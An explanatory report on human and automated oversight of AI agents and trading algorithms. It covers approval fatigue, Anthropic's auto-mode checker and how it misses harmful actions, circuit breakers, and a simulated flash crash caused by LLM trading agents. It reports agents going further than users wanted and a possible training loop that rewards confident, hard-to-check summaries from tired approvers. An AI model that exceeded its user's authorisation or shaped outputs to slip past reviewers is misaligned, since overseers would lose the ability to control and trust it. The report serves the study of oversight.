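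In 72 percent of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. A person who read the whole record might have noticed, but supervisors don't have time to do that. Searching for contradictions would be much quicker, provided the search did not also turn up many harmless ones. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so they could not say how often successful runs contain similar warnings. They also used an AI model to annotate the runs, though in most of the cases they compared with human labels, it placed the error at or before the step people had judged decisive.

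### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They start from Bainbridge's point that people who rarely have to step in lose practice and lose track of the work. Their approvals then become quicker and less informed.

Developers of AI agents often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it in training, a step that older kinds of automation mostly lacked. A tired supervisor tends to approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals would make the summaries more confident and the plans easier to skim, and both would be harder to question. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer depends on careful checking.

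The argument combines a decline within one session, a loss of skill over months or years, and an effect on the next generation of AI systems. The evidence for a decline within a session is fairly good. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, in line with decades of research on vigilance. But reviewers can also improve over a session when somebody tells them what they missed. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how they had done. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests and understood the results better, though some of the improvement may be ordinary practice with the tasks.

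There is much less evidence of a lasting loss of skill among overseers. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI is different from supervising it, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches. In the Python experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at finding defects than people with less.

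Programming skill did matter in that experiment. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If years of using agents make programmers less skilled, it is reasonable to expect their oversight to suffer, but it is doubtful whether agents have that effect.

Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential", and it is still a hypothesis. The code-review study shows how developers could miss it. If the approval rate for a company's agents rose from 30.5 to 36.6 percent, the company would probably see this as good news, whether the code had improved or the reviewers had given up.

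One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they come up. They also think the technology is changing too fast for people's habits to catch up. This is only partly convincing, since the Python programmers adapted within a single session. But they did so after learning their results, and someone who approves a subtly faulty command may never learn that it was faulty.

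Another objection is that better explanations and records would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person still has to read them, and that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. This seems right, since a clearer record can still be 200,000 words long.

### Reviewing fewer things

A supervisor can check each item more carefully by checking fewer of them. A supervisor with 30 minutes to check 100 permission requests has 18 seconds for each. If software picks out the ten riskiest and the supervisor checks only those, each gets three minutes.

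Whether this catches more dangerous requests depends on how well the software selects requests and how much more the reviewer catches with extra time. Suppose the reviewer catches 20 percent of dangerous requests in 18 seconds each and 70 percent in three minutes each, and the ten requests the software selects include 90 percent of the dangerous ones. The reviewer then catches 63 percent of all dangerous requests (0.9 × 0.7), about three times as many as before. If the software picked at random, the reviewer would catch only 7 percent.

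Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they fit. They also suggest that the company could specify in advance what the agent may do alone, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgement. Finally, they suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which takes longer but makes automation bias less likely.

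Reviewing plans seems promising because users reject so many of them. However, an agent with a sensible plan to "tidy up old files" can still delete the wrong folder. Approving a plan lets the user make one good decision instead of many small ones, but something else must check that the agent follows the plan.

### Planting errors

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. The researchers warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff.

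Planting errors is a useful way to measure how well people check AI output. Anthropic's experiment did this, and it revealed far more than the approval rate did. In the Python study, too, people's confidence was no guide to the 39 percent success rate.

It is less certain how long a planted error keeps people alert. In the Python experiment, some of the agent's errors were obvious because the automatic tests failed. When the task right after one of these errors had a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the difference could easily be smaller than it looks. But if one correct task is enough to make people relax, a firm would have to plant errors in a large share of the work to keep reviewers careful, and each planted error takes up time they could spend on real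 ones.

### Letting another model check

Software can do much of the checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model decides whether each potentially risky action may go ahead. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, it reasons about the action more carefully. The second model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

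The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. The second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent, so a person checking every blocked action would see about 40 false alarms instead of 10,000 requests. Usually nobody has to check, because the agent looks for a safer way to continue when an action is blocked. It stops and asks for help after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

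In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught dangerous commands 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Auto mode's performance did not decline as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

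The checker does worse on subtler cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

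The true miss rate could be higher than 17 percent, because harmful actions that nobody noticed could not be in the sample. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from cases where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

In the experiment, people caught few of the dangerous commands that the automated checker missed. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people had refused only six of those, or about 5 percent. Adding the human reviewers would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

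Anthropic's testers were clicking through routine requests. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if they review them more carefully than the testers did. A person with half an hour to check one important change is much more likely to catch a problem than someone who has just approved fifty requests.

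## Automatic limits and pauses in trading

A trading program that responds within 29 microseconds cannot wait for a second model to check its next order, as a coding agent can with its next command. The checks on its orders therefore have to be very simple, often just a comparison between two numbers. These checks let one machine stop another. Exchanges can also slow the market enough for people to take part, although some of their delays are far too short for that.

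### Checks before an order leaves the firm

A trading firm can compare every order with limits people set in advance. A price check rejects an offer to pay $500 for a $50 share, and a size check rejects an order for a million shares from a desk that usually trades a few thousand. Neither check would catch a program that sends thousands of ordinary orders by mistake. To catch that, the firm has to add up its total exposure, meaning everything it has bought or sold and not yet offset.

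Suppose a faulty program buys $10,000 worth of shares at the market price a thousand times a second. Each order looks normal, but with a $2 million exposure limit, the software accepts 200 orders and starts rejecting them after a fifth of a second, about as long as a person takes to press a button when they see a flash they are expecting. If the firm then sells the shares for 1 percent less than it paid, the fault costs $20,000. Without the limit, a trader who stopped the program after one minute would be left with $600 million of shares, and selling them at the same 1 percent discount would lose $6 million.

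The SEC required American brokers to set such limits in its market access rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Brokers that trade directly on an exchange or lend their access to customers must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes. As worded on Nasdaq's website, the rule applies the thresholds to each customer and to the broker as a whole, and brokers must enforce them by rejecting orders, so a screen that only warns a supervisor would not be enough.

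The rule already applied to Knight Capital when its router malfunctioned in 2012, and the SEC's case against Knight was the first to enforce it. Among other failings, Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders reached the market. The SEC gave the example of comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, this check rejects the next purchase, even if nobody knows why the router is still buying.

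Where a check is placed matters as much as the limit it enforces. A check placed before Knight's router would have approved the 212 customer orders, which were sound, and missed the millions of orders that the router generated from them. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

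### Hard blocks, soft blocks and kill switches

A firm can use a hard block to stop orders too large to be legitimate, and a soft block, which the trader can override, for orders that are unusual but sometimes right. Suppose a desk sends a thousand orders a day, nearly all of them under $5 million, but a few times a year a client needs to sell $80 million of shares. With a hard block at $100 million and a soft block at $20 million, traders rarely see a warning and have good reason to read it. If the soft block starts at $2 million, they may see a hundred warnings a day and will soon click through them, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 at once.

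A soft block therefore puts a person in the loop, with all the weaknesses of approving things one by one. The firm could ask a second person to approve each override, which would delay the client's order but do little harm if it happened only a few times a year.

If a bad order gets past these checks, the firm needs a kill switch, which immediately cancels a system's open orders and stops new ones. According to Wang and Saxena, the European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires firms to check orders before sending them and to have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of American banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting protocols for their AI models.

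A kill switch can't undo completed trades. Suppose a program buys $5 million of one oil company's shares and is about to sell $5 million of another's, so that a fall in the oil price would hurt the firm very little. Stopping the program between the two trades leaves the firm with an unprotected $5 million bet on oil. That is usually better than letting a faulty program continue, and the position stops growing while people decide what to do. But a trader who isn't sure the program is faulty has a reason to hesitate.

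A manual kill switch also works only as fast as someone notices the fault. A firm can avoid this delay by having software trigger the switch when losses pass a certain amount. The main drawback is that a sudden but harmless market move will sometimes shut down a program that was working properly.

### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

No firm's own limits can prevent a crash that many firms cause together, so American exchanges use a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. According to the New York Stock Exchange, it replaced trading halts for individual stocks that were introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010.

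The system sets a band around the average price of the trades in the previous five minutes, called the reference price, and no trade may take place outside that band. For shares that cost more than $3, Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives the width as 5 percent either way for the larger, more heavily traded shares and 10 percent for the rest. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40.00 over the past five minutes. The band runs from 5 percent below that price to 5 percent above it:

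40.00 × 0.95 = $38.00 and 40.00 × 1.05 = $42.00

A faulty program now tries to sell 500,000 shares at any price. The exchanges match its order with buyers at $39.90, $39.50 and so on down to $38.00, and then stop. The unsold shares remain on offer at $38.00. Because the best offer in the market equals the lower edge of the band, the stock enters a *limit state*, and a 15-second countdown begins.

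If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38.00 within 15 seconds, or the seller cancels them, ordinary trading continues. If not, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. The share then reopens with an auction on its main exchange.

According to the Federal Register (2013), the bands are for mistakes and for moments when buyers or sellers are briefly missing, while the pause is for more fundamental changes. If the shares in the example are still worth $40.00, somebody should be glad to buy them at $38.00, and the limit state will end quickly. But if the company has just lost its biggest customer, nobody may want its shares at $38.00, and traders need time to work out a new price.

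The price band works without human action. A 10 percent band around $15.25 would have stopped the 2012 collapse of BATS shares at about $13.73, before anyone could react. The 15-second countdown gives a trader who is already watching enough time to place or cancel an order. The five-minute pause is long enough to read a company announcement or phone a client. It would also have covered the three and a half minutes the Citigroup trader needed to cancel the order after noticing something was wrong, but not the ten minutes before that.

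A slow fall can fail to trigger the limits because the reference price follows the share price down. Suppose a share starts at $100 and loses $1 a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. After 20 minutes it costs $80. The average price over the last five minutes is $82.50, and the lower edge of the band is 5 percent below that, at about $78.38. The share has lost a fifth of its value without reaching the edge of the band. Most mini flash crashes don't trigger the limits either, because they are too small. A fall of 0.8 percent is well within a 5 percent band.

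SEC staff who studied the system's introduction found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades, whose prices are so far off that exchanges may cancel them. They also found that many limit states and pauses occurred in less heavily traded shares, and a large proportion occurred near the start of the day, when mini flash crashes are also common. But a count of errors doesn't measure how bad they were, so it wouldn't show the benefit of a band that reduced a 60 percent error to 10 percent.

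Overnight trading will test automatic limits under harder conditions. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reported that NYSE Arca would start trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, with temporary protections against volatility and revised halt rules. The overnight session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and has 20 percent price limits, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). A share with a reference price of $40 could fall to $32 before reaching the limit. Wide limits avoid constant interruptions when few orders are waiting, but they also allow larger errors when fewer people are awake to catch them.

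### When everything stops

American exchanges can also halt the whole share market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

Exchanges and regulators introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, and the arguments for them were largely about how people respond to a crash. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that a halt gives brokers time to contact their clients, who can then send new instructions or more money to cover their losses. It also reminds everyone that a market can absorb only so many sales at once. But a halt prevents people who need to sell from doing so, and nobody can learn the market price while there is no trading.

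The same work reports that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and some of the largest total losses. This is a reason not to expect halts to prevent crashes, but it is weak evidence that they make crashes worse, because a country with an unstable market has more reason to adopt strict rules.

The halts of March 2020 are just as hard to interpret. As the pandemic spread, trading stopped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time because the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. The index closed more than 7 percent down on the first three days and about 5 percent down on the fourth, so the halts did not generally turn the market around. It never fell the 13 percent needed for a second halt. Because investors had real and alarming news to respond to, a sensible test of a halt is whether it made trading more orderly, which closing prices don't measure.

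On 24 August 2015, the pauses added to the disruption. There were 1,278 Limit Up-Limit Down pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Many affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and normally trade close to its value. While trading in some of those shares was paused, traders could not be sure what a fund was worth or protect themselves by trading the shares it held. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

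Here the pauses gave people time but also far more to do. Five minutes is plenty of time to consider one share, but a trader with fifty paused shares has an average of six seconds for each, barely enough to read the name and the last price.

### Rushing to sell before a halt

A halt may also encourage the selling it is meant to calm. If traders expect a halt, those who want to sell later have a reason to sell now. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the limit. According to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits (2015)*, traders who fear being stuck with their shares place hasty orders at poor prices, which makes prices swing more and increases trading. The opposite is a cooling-off effect, in which trading grows calmer as the price nears the limit.

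In January 2016, China began stopping trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5 percent and closing the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would leave them unable to trade until the next day. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the halt took up 15 minutes of that time. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days.

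The statistical evidence is much less clear. Many studies examine price limits on single shares, which forbid trades beyond a certain price. In some markets, trading can continue at the limit. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* describes a magnet effect in Korean shares but a reversal in US government bond futures, and finds no consensus.

Even studies of the same country disagree. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets (2018)* used detailed records of all ordinary domestic shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011. It examined trade sizes, returns, volatility, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the number of waiting orders just before a share reached its limit. Trading cooled off before both upper and lower limits, and more strongly before lower ones. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash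 (2020)* found that the volume of sell orders grew the longer a share had been hard to trade, and interpreted this as a magnet effect. But in a crash, frightened investors would send more sell orders even without a limit, so the second result is less convincing.

Some of the disagreement may arise because limits differ in what they cover and how close they are to other limits. A share that falls towards a 10 percent limit on an ordinary day can trade again the next day, and its owner may have other shares to sell in the meantime. When the whole market is about to halt, the owner will soon be unable to sell any shares. The Chinese halts of 2016 created this pressure to sell early, and having two thresholds so close together made it worse.

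Price limits can also hold a price down after a fall. In the simulated market in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges (2023)*, many sell orders built up near the lower limit. Buyers had to fill these orders before the price could rise. If the limit moved before the old orders expired, sell orders built up at several prices instead of one.

### Delays too short for people

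Some rules slow trading by too little to give people time to react. The 350-microsecond speed bump that an American exchange introduced in 2016 is about 600 times shorter than a simple human reaction. It protects slower traders from faster ones. Incoming orders are delayed, but the exchange's own computers can update the prices of certain waiting orders without delay. When a share's price changes elsewhere, the exchange has time to correct an old offer before a fast program can take it. If the delay applied equally to every message, including these corrections, the messages would arrive in the same order as before and the fastest program would still trade first.

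Johnson thought the policy seemed reasonable, but with cases like Suncor's in mind, he warned that nobody knew how such delays would affect the whole network of exchanges. He wanted regulators to give researchers affordable access to data precise enough to find out.

Frequent batch auctions would remove most of the reward for speed. Eric Budish, who helped measure the races in London, has proposed them with other economists. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and match them all at one price, instead of matching each order as it arrives. Two orders that arrive 79 microseconds apart, the average gap in the London races, would land in different auctions less than once in a thousand times. If several programs wanted to buy an outdated offer at £10.00 when the share was worth £10.02, they would have to outbid each other, and the seller would get close to £10.02.

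A tenth of a second is still less than half the time a person needs for a simple reaction. A batch auction also can't add buyers when there are too few. In the earlier example, the seller of 1,100 shares received an average of $49.75. In a batch auction, all the shares would sell at a single price, no higher than the $49.50 that the last buyer was willing to pay. Unless other buyers joined during that tenth of a second, the seller would receive less than before.

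| Measure | Duration | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Order limits inside a firm | Immediate | Nothing, but people set the limits beforehand |
| Speed bump | 350 microseconds | Nothing |
| Frequent batch auction | About 0.1 seconds | Nothing |
| Limit state | Up to 15 seconds | Place or cancel an order, if already watching |
| Limit Up-Limit Down pause | 5 minutes | Read the news, phone a client or cancel a known mistake |
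| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Contact many clients and diagnose some faults |

### Four hundred AI agents and one false headline

Language-model agents create a problem that a single firm's order checks can easily miss. If 400 people's agents each sell 300 shares, every order is reasonable in size and price, but together they may crash the market. Wang and Saxena tested this as part of FARSIGHT, their framework for judging how well AI trading agents withstand crashes and attacks. They had reviewed 15 academic designs, none of which described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had published code, but none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

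They first asked three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, what each would do with 300 shares. Each model saw 108 situations three times. The situations varied in recent price changes and included either no news or one unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

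Without the headline, the models traded differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had fallen 6 percent and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought shares after a fall, but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

The models were also poor at recognising past hoaxes. All three sold everything when they read a version of the fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House that had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28 percent of cases when given the original message, and in most of the others it identified the message as a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96 percent of cases. It had apparently remembered the hoax rather than judged whether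 the report was credible. Luna did better and almost always held its shares, usually on the grounds that the report was unconfirmed.

Wang and Saxena then put agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market for a single share worth $100. Each agent owned 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, the time they had measured for TradingAgents, with the agents' turns spread over those four minutes. The price changed every second:

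price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is how much each share traded moves the price. It started at $0.0004 and rose to as much as five times that when prices became volatile. A group of value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100, and sold when it was above $100.

The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells, so roughly

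fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which would lower the price by $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6 percent. The false headline reached about 14 in 15 agents, so 400 DeepSeek agents would sell about 112,000 shares. That is slightly fewer than the program sold, but the agents would sell within four minutes, at 467 shares a second, which would lower the price by $5.83. In the simulation, the price fell further, by an average of 9.6 percent at its lowest point, probably because orders sometimes bunched together and the price became more sensitive as it fell.

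The researchers counted any fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92 percent of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents used.

Agents could also worsen a fall that began without a headline. A large sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent on its own, but by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, because they sold as their losses grew. Luna's agents did not worsen the fall. With faster DeepSeek agents, which decided every 60 seconds, the price fell 35.9 percent.

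### Why the pause never started

Wang and Saxena added the Limit Up-Limit Down rules to the market and repeated the headline test 100 times for each model, half with 200 agents and half with 400. Trading did not pause in any of these 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, much as in the example of the share that lost $1 a minute. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2 percent.

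The pause did help with the larger crash that started outside the agents. It stopped trading about twice per run and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 percent. The result of 0 out of 300 therefore applies to only one kind of crash, but it is the kind an attacker would cause with a false headline.

Two controls outside the language model did much better. The first froze new orders for ten minutes when the price fell in one minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. The second capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 percent. The freeze alone reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6 percent to 1.1 percent. The position and loss limits alone reduced it to 3.6 percent, but 6 percent of runs still crashed because agents sold before they had lost anything. Using both controls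 prevented every headline crash, and other falls were no deeper than they would have been without agents.

The effect of a loss limit depended heavily on what happened when an agent reached it. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells an agent's shares after a 3 percent loss instead of stopping it from trading. In 400 of 450 runs, the price collapsed by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. A stop-loss may be reasonable for an individual investor, but it works badly as a safeguard when hundreds of agents have the same one.

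Investors lost less by waiting out a freeze even when the bad news was true, at least in a market where somebody always knows what the share is worth. When the researchers cut the share's real value by 8 percent, agents trading without controls pushed the price another 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and many sold near the bottom. With both controls, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

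Even without a shock, the freeze stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times an hour because their own trades moved the price. With both controls on, their trading fell by more than half. A less sensitive threshold reduced the false halts to 1.5 an hour. A third control, which ignored headlines that no second source confirmed, prevented the headline crash without interrupting trading. But it had no effect on falls that began with sales, and when it failed for half of the 400 agents, 88 percent of runs crashed.

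### From simulated agents to real accounts

The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. It has one share with a fixed value, each agent sells everything in one order, and all agents make decisions at the same interval. The results depend heavily on that shared interval. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, although 600 still crashed it in 97 percent. When each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents crashed the market in no runs, but 400 crashed it in every run.

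Other checks support the main result. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna made each agent's decision live for ten minutes after the headline, and the market crashed about as often as before. The freeze and the position and loss limits worked in all 15 versions of the market the researchers tried. But every agent had these controls. If only one broker adopted them, its customers' agents would stop while the others kept selling.

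The market is also shallow, since selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes moves the price 2.6 percent. Wang and Saxena compare this market to that of a thinly traded stock but use the 5 percent band for large stocks. A thinly traded stock would normally have a 10 percent band, which would make a pause even less likely.

Many people already have agents that could trade like this. The American broker Robinhood (2026) announced in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. These accounts may depend on very few models. Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) that customers using the version built into Robinhood's app can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robinhood is offering OpenAI's GPT-Luna model free until the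 end of the year.

Wang and Saxena estimate that a market five times deeper than theirs would crash with 1,500 agents, and note that this is only about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts. The comparison makes the danger seem closer than it is, because the simulated agents are much richer. Customers held just over $250 million in these accounts, according to a Chinese transcript of Robinhood's October earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about $1,700 per account, while each simulated agent starts with $30,000 of shares. The 1,500 agents would hold $45 million, or about 18 percent of the money in Robinhood's agent accounts, and all of it would have to be in the same share. This is unlikely today, except perhaps in a share that is suddenly popular, but Robinhood says use of the accounts is accelerating.

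Robinhood's default settings also make it less likely that many agents will suddenly sell at once. A customer's agent has to ask for approval before each trade unless the customer turns this setting off. Even customers who approved every sale without thinking would do so at different times, and with 400 simulated agents, spreading out the orders was enough to prevent most crashes. But Robinhood also plans to let agents follow a strategy overnight while the customer sleeps, which will not work very well for anyone who leaves approval on.

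## The dispute over what human monitors should be asked to do

Robinhood's customers can choose whether to approve each trade, but the law requires professional trading firms in Europe to have people watching their algorithms. Many regulators and researchers doubt that watching is the best use of those people, but they disagree about what the monitors should do instead.

### Five seconds for the alert, no deadline for the person

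RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), sets out the detailed duties for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. Article 16 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must either the firm's risk managers or an independent control team. The independent team can belong to an outside company, but it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

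The monitoring software must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, but staff need only respond "in a timely manner". The firm must also have a process for acting as soon as possible after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary. The British version, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, has the same five-second rule. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* applies that rule to exchanges too, and requires them to limit the rate at which orders arrive.

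An alert that takes five seconds comes too late for a mini flash crash, which lasts less than half a second on average. It is quick enough for accidents like Knight's and Citigroup's, where the position grew by roughly $2 million a second. At that pace, a firm would have made about $10 million of unwanted trades by the time the alert appeared. If its staff then needed three and a half minutes to diagnose the fault and cancel the order, as the Citigroup trader did, the total would reach about $430 million. An instant alert would have prevented only the first $10 million. Citigroup's covering desk got its alerts almost immediately and still didn't realise that its own bank was selling.

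Article 16 does address two weaknesses from those accidents. Knight's engineers had no procedure for disconnecting the router, and a firm that has planned how to withdraw from the market should hesitate less to do so. The second watcher also helps, because if two people each miss 30 percent of faults independently, together they miss only 9 percent.

But their misses will often be related. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can correct a reviewer's ordinary mistakes but not a lack of understanding. In 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that firms might soon use trading agents that change as they run and are only partly understood by human traders (Reuters, 2024). A second reviewer who doesn't understand the agent either would add little protection.

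Article 16 also doesn't limit how long one person can monitor in one shift, or how many algorithms or alerts they can handle. Shift length and workload probably matter more than a difference of a second or two in when an alert arrives.

### The AI Act does not automatically cover trading

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

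The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not algorithmic trading. Alessio Azzutti, a law lecturer at the University of Glasgow, thinks trading should also count as high-risk. His paper *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology* proposes extending the Act's approach to trading, and finds the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, more detailed than the corresponding ones in MiFID II itself. But Article 14 of the Act contains nothing like the five-second rule, so a trading desk subject to it would have broader duties without a clearer idea of how fast its staff must respond.

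People can override a system if they have enough time and a working button. Requiring them to stay aware of automation bias is easier than getting them to do it. The programmers in the Python experiment knew the limits of the automatic tests and still left most of the hidden defects in place.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the Act, accepts that human oversight is necessary but warns that it may remain an illusion unless the conditions for doing it well become explicit. It recommends relying less on people to approve outputs as they appear and more on controls built into the organisation, including stress tests that examine incentives. This seems sensible, because reviewers have a good reason to skim if a bank rewards them for the number of cases they clear each hour, and training on automation bias won't remove that incentive.

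### Keeping a person at the screen

The best argument for keeping human monitors is that people notice things nobody told them to look for. The Citigroup trader found the mistake while checking a colleague's work in a different system. That check was not designed to catch bad orders, but it worked when the official alerts did not.

Requiring approval also adds little burden when the machine is slow and the decisions are few. The case for it is much weaker when there are hundreds of approvals, because of the approval fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed.

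Professional traders mostly seem to want people to keep the final say. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described current practice similarly. She said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

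A survey by the Bank and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), asked firms how much authority their agents had. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control. Agents could take actions within defined restrictions at 46 percent of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22 percent and had broad autonomy at only 2 percent.

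The percentages add up to 150, which means many firms must have agents at several levels. They also count firms rather than decisions, so a bank where one team lets an agent reorder office supplies could appear in the same group as a bank whose agent moves money. And the 80 percent figure doesn't show how much people contribute to the decisions they control, because someone who accepts every recommendation an agent makes is still formally in charge.

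### Responsibility for the whole process

Bank of England and FSB executives questioned the use of a human in the loop as an AI governance tool in May 2026. They wanted firms to make people responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before adopting generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. A month later, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability.

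In June, the FSB also asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, as reported in Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The practices cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling.

This approach puts responsibility on people who can change the system. Citigroup's London desk lacked a hard block that its New York desk had. The trader could have read the warnings more carefully but could not have installed the block that morning. An executive responsible for the whole process could have had it installed years earlier.

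It also makes the volume of output manageable. Suppose a bank's language model writes 10,000 letters a day, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take 833 hours, while checking 100 at random would take a little over eight, about one person's working day. If 5 percent of the letters contain an error, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

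If the checker recognises the error, the executive will almost certainly learn about the problem on the first day and can then fix its cause. But if only one of the 10,000 letters contains a disastrous mistake, the chance of finding it is 1 percent. Sampling therefore catches common errors but usually misses rare ones, which are what a trading firm mostly worries about.

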